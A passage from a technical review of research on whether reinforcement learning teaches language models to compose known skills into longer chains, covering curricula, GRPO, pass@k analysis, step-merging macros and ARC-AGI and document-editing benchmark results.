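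In the first experiment, the model was trained only on chains of three steps, first by imitation and then with RL. Adding RL to imitation raised its accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points, although it had never been trained on one alone. Accuracy on unseen chains of various lengths rose by an average of 40.3 points. So a model can learn parts from chains and use them separately. Qu's models, by contrast, could almost never perform G alone after learning it in mixed problems. Qu tested them before RL and used only two functions, so the problems had less variety to help the models separate G from the rest of the problem.

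RL on chains also worked better than RL on single functions. On four-step chains, the model scored 42.6% after the former and 14.8% after the latter. RL on single functions still helped somewhat, since imitation alone had left the model at 4.8%.

### Withholding a function

Kong and colleagues found that only chains repair a withheld skill. They removed eight of the 24 functions from RL, along with every chain that used them, and accuracy on chains that needed these functions fell at every length tested. Practicing the functions in isolation fell short mainly on longer chains. When they withheld a routing mechanism instead, shorter chains repaired the gap better than longer ones, perhaps because the mechanism is easier to pick out in shorter chains.

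This is good evidence that isolated practice cannot replace chains in RL. It does not show that isolated practice is useless for learning a new function, because the withheld functions were missing only from RL. The model had already imitated chains containing all 24 functions before the isolated practice began.

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues instead removed four functions from the imitation stage and kept them all in RL. The table shows accuracy on three-step chains.

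| Imitation data | Seen chains, before and after RL | Unseen chains, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | 83%, 98% | 22%, 55% |
| Four functions missing | 84%, 96% | 15%, 36% |

Missing functions hardly affected the familiar chains but reduced the gain on unseen ones from 33 points to 21. Learning the parts early clearly helped, but the model still improved with four functions missing. The averages don't show whether it ever learned to use those four.

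Kong and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary models by comparing how Qwen3-4B and its thinking version solved 643 mathematics problems. The thinking version used a wider variety of two- and three-step sequences. This fits their account, but the two models may differ in ways other than RL, and more varied sequences are not necessarily better.

### Facts from memory and facts from the prompt

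*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* takes nearly the opposite position to Kong and colleagues on what a model should imitate first. Its experiment uses questions about invented people. The model memorises some facts from biographies during training and gets others only in the prompt. For example, one question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt identifies the editor, and the model has to recall who the partner is and what they do.

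The team treats recalling memorised facts and using facts from the prompt as two atomic skills. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions that need only memory and questions that need only the prompt, and another on questions that need both. The tests covered three degrees of novelty. Some questions followed a familiar path of relations, such as business partner and then occupation. Others put familiar relations in a new order. The hardest, which the team calls zero-shot, included a relation that appeared in no training question.

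| Supervised fine-tuning on | Familiar paths | New paths | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

All the scores are for combined questions. Training on combined questions worked far better than separate training for familiar paths and for new paths made of familiar relations. Separate training did better only on zero-shot questions, and its advantage there was modest before RL. An appendix gives 7.8% instead of 18.4% for what appears to be the same zero-shot test, but the ranking is the same with either figure.

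After RL on 12,800 combined questions, the copy that had learned the skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy at all three levels, while the copies fine-tuned on combined questions gained very little. Because a model with 90% accuracy may have little left to learn from RL on the same kind of question, the team also fine-tuned other copies on just 10% or 20% of the combined questions, so that they started RL at about the same accuracy as the copy trained on separate skills. These copies also improved very little.

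Copies trained on only one of the two skills did not generalise well after RL either, which supports the claim that both are necessary. But they gained more from RL than the copy trained on combined questions, even though combined questions give practice in both recalling facts and reading them from the prompt. This would be odd if only the number of skills a model has mattered. Imitating combined solutions may have made the model rigid rather than left it without the skills.

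The mistakes changed in a similar way to those in the string experiment. Before RL, the copy trained on separate skills made its first error 18.5% of the way along the path on average, and 86% of these first errors involved facts from the prompt. After RL, the first error came 71.8% of the way along on average, and 70% involved facts from memory. The model had become better at connecting the two sources, and its remaining errors were mostly failures to recall a fact.

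The word "atomic" is misleading here, because even the questions that need only memory or only the prompt involve paths of two to five relations. The model trained on separate skills had therefore practised chaining facts thousands of times before RL, and only had to learn to switch between sources within a chain. Its success doesn't show that practice on single steps prepares a model for composition.

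### Imitation compared with RL

In these experiments, imitation taught models the combinations they saw better than it taught composition in general. After imitation, Kong and colleagues' model solved 83% of seen three-step chains and 22% of unseen ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* also took the model that knew both skills and trained it further on the same combined questions, once with fine-tuning and once with RL. Fine-tuning gave the best results on familiar paths, but RL more than doubled its accuracy on zero-shot questions.

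The reason for RL's advantage is less clear. Kong and colleagues' calculation cannot explain why RL outperformed rejection fine-tuning in the string experiment. Rejection fine-tuning also samples the model's own attempts and keeps the correct ones, so useful choices should become more common under both methods.

Three differences could help explain why RL worked much better than rejection fine-tuning. RL makes wrong attempts less likely, whereas rejection fine-tuning only discards them, which does nothing directly to discourage a habit such as stopping after one function. RL also updates the model after small batches and samples new attempts from the updated version, while Yuan and colleagues built a whole new set of solutions before each round of rejection fine-tuning. The learning rates differed too, by a factor of 20. Yuan and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, so their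 experiment does not show why RL did better.

Their stronger claim, that RL is essential for learning to compose, is too broad. Liang and colleagues' model, trained on three-step chains with supervised fine-tuning alone, solved most nine-step chains. The solutions it imitated included a record of progress at every step, whereas Llama's solutions in the string experiment were free-form. Imitation can apparently teach composition when the solutions show explicitly how the steps connect.

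RL on chains can also fail, as it did in *Select and Improve* when the fine-tuning data contained no chains. The model had learned to solve single arithmetic problems with 11 relabelled numbers. The paper describes the failure as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, since both models knew the parts.

The starting length may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began RL with pairs, which their model could probably solve occasionally, while the arithmetic model had to begin with at least three problems in a row. The arithmetic model had also imitated solutions in a fixed format that always ended after one problem, so it may have learned to stop there, much like a model trained only on requests for one function call. Under either explanation, knowing the parts was not enough for RL to start improving the arithmetic model's chains.

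### When practice on the parts helps

The evidence that models need the parts is good, but some of it is stronger than the rest. Qu's models never solved a mixed problem when they had learned F but not G, and those problems can't be solved without both. The Countdown result and the results from copies trained on only one source of facts also suggest that models need the parts, with the complications already described. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of imitation training, RL still helped, but less. A model may not need to practice a part separately beforehand if it can learn that part from chains.

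The evidence that learning the parts is not enough is stronger, because it recurs across string functions, data structures and questions about people. But the role of isolated practice differed between experiments. In the string experiment, the model needed first-stage practice on single functions because it never saw the definitions again and had no other way to learn what func_16 does. Further RL on single functions then added little, because the missing skill was combining them. Like this further RL, Kong and colleagues' isolated practice came after the model had met the functions, and it took the place of practice on chains.

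The remaining conflict is over what a model should imitate before RL. Kong and colleagues found that imitating chains of two and three steps prepared a model better than imitating single functions, even for problems with only one function. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* recommends teaching the skills separately. The two recommendations are closer than they seem, because those separate skills already involve chains, so both models that did well had imitated chains before RL.

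Another result from Kong and colleagues may explain why imitating the combined questions worked so badly. They varied the overlap between the chains used for imitation and those used for RL. Accuracy on unseen chains was highest when the two sets had no chains in common, and lowest when imitation had already included every chain used in RL. In the experiment with invented people, the copy that imitated combined questions then received RL on more such questions, many of which probably followed paths it had already imitated. For the copy that had learned the skills separately, every path that mixed memory with the prompt was new. Its larger gain may therefore come as much from the new combinations in RL as from having learned the parts first.

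## When no complete solution is ever sampled

RL that rewards only final answers has nothing to reinforce if a model never gets a whole chain right, even if the model can perform each step perfectly on its own. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs of functions when RL began, so it had correct answers to learn from.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Yuan and colleagues, like many other researchers, used a form of RL called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, then scores each answer against its group, the answers that the model sampled for the same problem. This score is the answer's *advantage*:

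advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewards for that problem then have no effect on the model.

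A chain with nine correct steps and one mistake therefore gets the same zero reward as nonsense. Good primitives help only by making a completely correct chain more likely. If a model completes a chain once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer. Other parts of the reward can still change the model, but not necessarily in a useful way, as Park and colleagues' failed Countdown runs showed.

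### Base models that catch up

If RL needs correct answers to start from, it may only make existing solutions more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

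RL can raise a model's average score and still reduce the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, it would almost certainly have solved both before RL, and now it solves only the first.

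Yue and colleagues also measured how much probability the original models gave to the RL-trained models' solutions. They concluded that these solutions were already within the original models' range. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions let a model solve problems it could not solve before.

Yuan and colleagues compared their string-function model before RL with a copy trained with RL on single functions and pairs. As the number of attempts increased, the gap between the two shrank on problems with one or two functions, as it had for Yue's team, but it grew on problems with three to six. With five functions, the trained copy led by 4 percentage points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024. A copy trained with RL on single functions alone stayed close to the starting model at almost every problem length.

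They conclude that earlier studies used tasks that the original models could already solve with enough attempts, so the models had little new to learn from RL. Averaging scores across easy and hard problems can also hide a gain on the hard ones. These points explain why the two teams' results differ, but they don't settle whether RL created the ability to solve the longer chains.

### What pass@k can show

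Making rare solutions more common can produce a lead that widens with more attempts, so a widening lead does not prove that a model has gained a new ability. For example, RL might raise the probability of a correct answer on every problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
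| 1,024 | 10% | 64% | 54 |
| 10,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | 37 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0 |

A tester who stopped at 1,024 attempts would see only the growing difference, so the five-function result is compatible with RL having made very rare solutions much more common. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found must have a different explanation. RL must have made correct answers rarer on some problems, because an equal increase on every problem could never put the original model ahead.

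Taken literally, the claim that RL only makes existing solutions more likely is almost impossible to refute, because every possible solution already has some probability before RL. In practice, it matters whether correct solutions are common enough to find with a feasible number of samples. Qu calls this *full-solution support*, or *support* for short. Pass@k measures support for a chosen number of attempts, and a score of zero shows only that correct solutions are too rare for the test to detect.

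Yue and colleagues' sampling settings also excluded some solutions, however many answers the model produced. Each token was sampled only from the most likely options that together held 95% of the probability.

Guessing can also inflate the score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue's team therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. They found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the original model solved in less than 5% of attempts, and for five of six AIME problems, after leaving out one unclear case. Lucky guesses are much less of a concern when the answer is a program, which has to pass a set of tests, or a string, which has far more possible values.

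### Three starting points for RL

A score near zero also doesn't show why a model fails. It may lack one of the steps, or it may have all of them and never connect them correctly. In a single-author preprint, Qu argues that there is no general answer to whether RL creates ability, because the effect depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu defines three regimes using two measurements of this starting point, support and the coverage score for isolated primitives.

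| Regime | Complete solutions before RL | Primitives before RL | Expected effect of RL | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Sampling finds them | Reliable | Large gain at one attempt, small gain at many | RL alone |
| Composition-limited | Absent or very rare | Reliable | Gain at both if training samples any correct chains, otherwise none | Example chains, shorter chains first, or rewards for intermediate steps |
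| Acquisition-limited | Absent or very rare | At least one missing or unreliable | Little or none | Teach the missing primitive before or alongside RL |

On this account, Yue's team mostly studied amplification, while the longer string problems were composition-limited. The boundaries between categories aren't sharp, and Qu gives no rule for drawing them. For example, a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts counts as available only if the training run can sample that many.

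Qu tested the scheme on the three small models that had learned F and G separately but solved none of the mixed problems, which each required two to four operations. Some copies of these models then trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed chains, and all copies went through the same RL. A model earned a reward only if every intermediate string and the answer were correct. Figures after RL are averages of three runs.

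| Model | Example chains | One attempt, before and after RL | 64 attempts, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6%, 45% | 18%, 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75%, 99% | 89%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5%, 31% | 7%, 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19%, 87% | 53%, 97% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0%, 48% | 0%, 50% |
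| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55%, 98% | 63%, 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96%, 99% | 99%, 100% |

The two Qwen models had both primitives but gained nothing from RL at first, and 100 example chains were enough for RL to start working. With 100 examples, RL increased the share of problems that Qwen3 solved within 64 attempts, so it did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already solve. With 300 examples, most of the gain was in the share solved on the first attempt, as Qu expects for amplification.

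Gemma seems to contradict the rule, because it improved without any example chains. Qu found in its training logs that the untrained copy had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. A model with that rate would quite likely score zero on the test, which consisted of 9,600 attempts. Support therefore has to be measured on the problems that training will use, with the same number of attempts.

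This explanation is plausible, but Qu found it only after seeing the result and gives no matching count for the two Qwen models. An average near 50% over three runs could also mean that some runs succeeded and others failed. Training on isolated operations may also have caused part of the initial failure, since every solution in that training ended after one operation.

The experiment also shows that example chains help more when a model already knows the primitives. Copies that had learned only F still gained nothing from RL after 100 example chains. After 300, Qwen3 reached 17% with RL if it had started with only F and 99% if it had started with both operations. Some of this difference could come from the extra training on G, though in practice learning a primitive beforehand involves extra training.

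### Supplying a few solutions

Cai and colleagues used a similar remedy on ordinary mathematics. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They chose 10 problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it had not solved within 256. A teacher model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, and the team trained the student model on those solutions before RL. They repeated the procedure three times because the problems that were slightly too hard for the model changed as it improved.

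They avoided running RL only on unsolved problems, since most groups would then contain no correct answer. When unsolved problems dominated, they mixed in easier ones. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, this procedure raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

This result is consistent with Yue and colleagues, who also found that solutions from a teacher could extend a model's range. It suggests that RL needs very little help of this kind. However, two of the three benchmarks were AIME competitions, where guessing contributes more to the score as the number of attempts rises.

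### Building chains in stages

Short chains can provide the first correct answers without a teacher. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems by chaining grade-school word problems from GSM8K. In their example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. The next problem multiplies this answer by ten to get the price of Betty's wallet, $100. Betty has half of the price, and her relatives give her another $45, so she still needs $5. The last problem uses this 5 as the number of pages in each letter James writes to two friends twice a week, so he writes 1,040 pages a year.

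A program can build chains of any length this way and calculate their final answers, so nobody has to write new solutions. Motwani's team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single problems first, then on chains of two, three, four and five. Each stage lasted 200 training steps and rewarded only the final answer. They compared this curriculum with three other ways of using the same amount of computation.

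| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

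The curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of four and five problems. It also helped slightly on chains longer than any in training, raising accuracy on chains of eight from zero to 2.2%. Training on chains up to a given length also improved accuracy on the next length. For example, after training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four, so the next stage began with more correct answers to reinforce.

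A shortage of correct answers doesn't explain all of these results. Training on the random mixture made the model much worse at chains, even though the mixture included single problems, which the model usually solved. That harm must have some other cause, such as unstable training. Training on chains of five also began with some successes, since the model solved 3.6% of them. The experiment does show that the order of training mattered a great deal in this setup.

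Motwani and colleagues propose a simple model of why chains are hard. The probability of still being correct after step *j* is

s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

where *p* is the accuracy on a single problem and σ_j is the reliability of everything else that step *j* requires, such as keeping track of earlier answers. If σ is 1 at every step, this becomes the product rule. Dividing the measured accuracies gives a σ of about 0.51 for the second problem before training and about 0.79 after the curriculum. Even then the chains remained well below the product rule, which predicts 47% for five problems at 86% each, compared with the measured 9.8%.

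σ may also include effects that have little to do with connecting steps. The single problems come from a well-known benchmark that the model may have seen in training, while the chains change the numbers in them. A fairer value of *p* would come from posing the changed problems one at a time.

The same model explains why it is inefficient to start training with long chains. The useful signal in a batch of answers is proportional to the number of answers times the probability of success. If each of ten steps succeeds half the time, about one chain in a thousand earns a reward, and every added step doubles the number of answers needed. If training first makes the earlier steps reliable, the number needed grows only in proportion to the length of the chain.

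The proof assumes that the model nearly masters each step before moving on, doesn't forget earlier steps, and uses separate parameters for each one. But in the experiment, the model moved on from pairs at only 56% accuracy. *h1* claims only that a curriculum "could achieve" the exponential saving in the abstract of its ICML 2026 version.

Training on chains of easy problems also helped with harder mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after RL on ordinary GSM8K problems. On AIME 2024 it rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half to three problems out of 30. The largest gain outside mathematics was in propositional logic, from 22.9% to 47.1%, while accuracy on geometry fell from 3.7% to 2.6%.

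On chains of six to eight problems, the curriculum model still clearly outperformed the starting model at 128 attempts, but the model trained on single problems did not. Motwani and colleagues take this as proof of new capabilities. As with the five-function result, however, 128 attempts are not enough to tell whether the starting model can never produce a solution or only rarely does.

### Making easy problems useful again

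GRPO also provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is right, which happens more often as a model improves. When Qwen3-4B was trained with RL on 12,000 mathematics problems, the share for which all sampled answers were correct rose to about 75%, while only about 5% had no correct sampled answer. *Composition-RL* joins existing problems to turn ones the model has mastered into harder ones.

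A language model joins two problems in three steps. It gives the answer to the first problem a name, such as X for the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. It replaces a number in the second problem, say 1, with a variable Y. Then it connects the two with the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." Y is still 1, so the answer to the second problem stays the same.

In models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, training on joined problems raised average scores on standard benchmarks by 2.2 to 11.5 percentage points more than training on the original problems did, with the same number of problems and updates. Two controls with the 4B model show that the connection between the joined problems mattered.

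| Training problems for the 4B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Two problems side by side, with no connection | 24.8% |
| Joined problems with the intermediate value supplied | 28.0% |
| Joined problems | 30.3% |

Training on pairs of unconnected problems, which also make a longer task, lowered the score. Joining the problems stopped helping when the intermediate value was supplied. The model apparently gained from having to work out a result and use it later, which is closer to composition than extra length is. The reward checked only the final answer, but just 0.43% of the answers examined reached the correct one with a wrong intermediate value, so rewarding a correct final answer almost always rewarded a correct intermediate value too.

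Training on joined problems worked best in stages here too. The 4B model averaged 34.4% after training on single problems and then pairs, and 36.4% after a further stage with three joined problems. Starting directly with three gave 29.8%, slightly less than starting directly with pairs. The staged versions also trained longer, so problem order may not account for the whole gain.

Joining problems into a chain cannot make an unsolved problem solvable, because the chain is at least as hard as the problem itself. Joining helps when the model has nearly mastered the parts and can still occasionally solve the whole chain. If the model never samples a correct answer to a problem, it first needs an easier problem or an example.

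### Steps that merge into larger ones

None of these experiments directly shows what changes inside a chain when RL makes that chain possible. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which a program can check every step. A list of rules lets a single letter expand into a string and that string contract back into the letter. They trained a small model from scratch on random sequences of expansions and contractions, so they knew exactly what it had practised. They then used RL to reward it for contracting a long string back to a particular letter.

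The model had to finish within 256 tokens. It could solve the easiest problems within that limit by applying one rule at a time, but solving the others this way took one to four more steps than the limit allowed. Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although training had included nothing harder than the middle group.

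The model did this by merging steps. If one rule contracts "ae" to "c" and another contracts "bc" to "a", it can write "bae" as "a" in one step. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a *macro*. RL first made the model better at applying single rules. Macros started to become more common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single rules after about 12,500. By the end, most macros the model wrote were ones it had used earlier in training. The model also learned to perform independent contractions simultaneously.

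The easier problems probably made this possible. They made up 60% of the training data and gave the model correct answers from the start, much like the short chains in a curriculum. Macros also appeared earlier and more often when the model's training data before RL contained many contractions in a row. Another model that saw about as many contractions, but fewer of them in a row, developed far fewer macros.

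Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It also taught many invalid shortcuts, since a chain could contain a false step and still end in the right letter. GRPO compares how common a shortcut is in right and wrong answers to the same problem. The direction of its update depends on

(share of right answers with the shortcut) − (share of wrong answers with the shortcut)

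Suppose two of eight answers are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of these and in four of the six wrong ones. The shortcut's frequency in right answers minus its frequency in wrong ones is 1/2 − 4/6, which is negative, so GRPO makes the shortcut less common. Rejection fine-tuning would imitate the shortcut in the right answer. This comparison is better evidence than the string experiment that learning from failures gives RL an advantage, because both methods used the same problems, group sizes and optimizer. GRPO still needs at least one right answer in the group to learn from failures.

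### Whether a merged step is a new primitive

The macros in the letter task are fixed strings, so the model could have memorised them. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, in which gates combine true and false values. They taught it to remove one gate at a time, using meaningless names for the gates, and then ran RL with a limit of 128 tokens. Within that limit, the model could solve only the easiest circuits one gate at a time.

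Before RL, the model solved 39 of the 40 easiest circuits and very few of the others, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with only 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in the four harder groups. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro. A program checked every step, so none of them depended on a false shortcut.

With a higher token limit, the model before RL could presumably have solved many of these circuits one gate at a time. RL taught it a shorter way to solve them, not how to solve a kind of problem for which it had no method.

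The next table shows how often the trained model applied four macros correctly to new circuits. X and Y stand for any part of a circuit, and "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.

| Macro | Needed during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X exclusive-or (Y exclusive-or Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y exclusive-or not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y exclusive-or Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
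| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

None of the model's examples contained any of these macros. The model applied the first two to new variables every time, so it had learned an operation and not just particular strings. The third works similarly, by removing a part that is always true or always false. The fourth requires a different kind of simplification, and the model never used it.

If a primitive is anything a model can reliably do in one step, the first two macros qualify. They resemble the options of Sutton, Precup and Singh, except that no separate policy chooses them. An experimenter can still split each macro into two gate removals that the model learned earlier, so it counts as a composition if the list of primitives is the steps taught before RL, and as a primitive if the list is drawn from the model's later solutions.

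Merging steps affects horizon measurements. If a model merges every two steps, a chain of 100 written steps becomes one of 50. At 99% accuracy per written step, its chance of success rises from 37% to 61%, provided merged steps are as reliable as single ones. This gain would look like better composition to a tester who kept the old list, but like a shorter chain to one who used the new list. To compare a model before and after RL, the tester has to use the same list both times.

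It is also unclear whether the model still performs both removals internally when it writes only one. A tester could teach the model a new meaning for one gate, using only single removals, and then check whether the macro's result changes to match. If it did, the model would still be composing the two steps; otherwise, the macro would have become a separate operation.

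## Whether the gap persists in the strongest models

Most of the controlled experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and tasks the experimenters invented. Outside researchers can't repeat them on the strongest models, because they don't know what those models were trained on and can't withhold a skill from their training. For these models, the evidence comes mainly from puzzle scores, reviews of agents' work and the length of the tasks agents complete. These measures score whole tasks without testing the primitives separately, so they can't establish whether composition is the bottleneck. They can still show whether strong models fail where they should if the claim is true.

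### Puzzles that combine several rules

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. In the ARC format, as *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the one hidden rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a major aim of this version was to test whether solvers can combine known rules in new ways. The solver may have to apply several rules together or in sequence, apply a rule differently depending on context, or interpret a symbol defined in the puzzle.

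In a puzzle invented for illustration, each grid has a key in one corner, made of three small shapes with one, two and three holes, each in a different colour. Larger grey shapes fill the rest of the grid. In the finished grid, each grey shape takes the colour the key gives for its number of holes, except that shapes touching the edge stay grey. The key changes from one input-output pair to the next. The solver has to separate the shapes, count their holes, look up the colours and check which shapes touch the edge. If two holes meant blue in the examples but mean red in the new grid, a solver that paints a two-holed shape blue has counted the holes and filled in the shape correctly but used a key from the examples.

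OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in May 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, calls composition the hardest of six kinds of reasoning in these puzzles and lists a best score of 54.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. The designers believe that every puzzle is new, so this last score is strong evidence against a general inability to combine a few rules in an unfamiliar way.

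These scores are weaker evidence about what improved. Nobody tested o3 on the individual steps of these puzzles, so its low score could have come from misreading grids, miscounting holes, or composing the steps poorly. Developers may also have trained later models on similar puzzles. Because the puzzles are short (human test-takers needed 2.7 minutes on average), a high score doesn't show that a model can carry out a long chain of steps correctly.

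Some experiments suggest that scale alone could produce such a gain. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (NeurIPS 2025), Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks learned to handle new combinations of task components as the data and network size increased. This worked only when the training tasks covered the space of possible combinations well enough. Park and colleagues' result from training on half of the Countdown patterns is consistent with this. Outsiders can't check whether a commercial model's training tasks meet this condition, because the training data are secret. An older study, *-CFQ* (2020), was less encouraging. It tested models on translating questions into database queries. More training data kept reducing the errors on new combinations, but these remained difficult at every size.

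Strong models have also improved at composing without written steps, where Yu and colleagues found the largest failures. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks it had to answer without written reasoning. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several dependent steps, including ARC-AGI-2 and multi-hop look-ups. The rough estimate is that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. From data up to April 2026, the same testers had predicted only that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028. The estimate is very uncertain because Astra scored near the top of the test's range, but a gap measured on direct answers in 2025 may be much smaller now.

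### What the model carries from move to move

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline, so it is not just the share of games solved.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two *harnesses*, the programs that pass the game to the model and return its moves. With the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and replaces long histories with a summary, which is called *compaction*. The table gives Astra's scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

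| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the difference is still 36 points. Effort hardly changed the score when the harness preserved the reasoning. With the Standard harness, the score mostly rose with effort, perhaps because a model that has lost its earlier thinking can partly make up for it by thinking again.

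OpenAI had found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in making its own settings look good, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support the same conclusion.

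This is good evidence that carrying information forward can limit a strong model, because the model and the games stayed the same. The result resembles what Liang and colleagues found when they shortened the written steps in Atom-Task. But the two harnesses differ in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from the retained reasoning and how much from compaction.

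Whether the lower score reflects a failure of composition depends on what information a fair test should give the model. In the Standard harness, the model chooses its own notes. Knowing what a later step will need is part of connecting steps, so a low score could count as such a failure. But a person playing the same game remembers their earlier thoughts, and OpenAI trains its models with theirs available. The low score may therefore show only that the harness removed information the model had learned to rely on.

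Retaining earlier reasoning does not help in every task. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, the model needs only the last total, and removing its earlier reasoning may even have helped. In a game, however, a move may depend on something the player discovered a hundred moves before.

Astra shows almost no gap on ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning is preserved. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much work outside the games.

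### Single edits and combined edits

*WordEval* (November 2026) comes closer to separating primitives from composition. It gave eight agent systems requests for single edits to Word documents and requests that combined several edits. All eight did worse on the combined requests, by 3.2 to 19.1 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the square of the single-edit rate, which is the product rule's prediction for a request with two edits.

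| Model | Single edits | Combined edits | Predicted for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.9% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.2% | 39.6% | 33.9% |

All three models scored above the prediction, and requests with more than two edits would lower the prediction further. By the standard of premise 3, these averages show no excess failure. Opus 5's drop is also small in absolute terms, and its overall score of 87.1% was higher than the three human participants' average of 82.8%.

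However, these results could hide a failure of composition if errors cluster in certain documents or if the combined requests contain easier edits than the single ones. Gemini and GLM were almost equal on single edits, but GLM scored more than nine points lower on combined ones. GLM may be worse at combining edits, or Gemini's errors may be concentrated in fewer of the combined requests.

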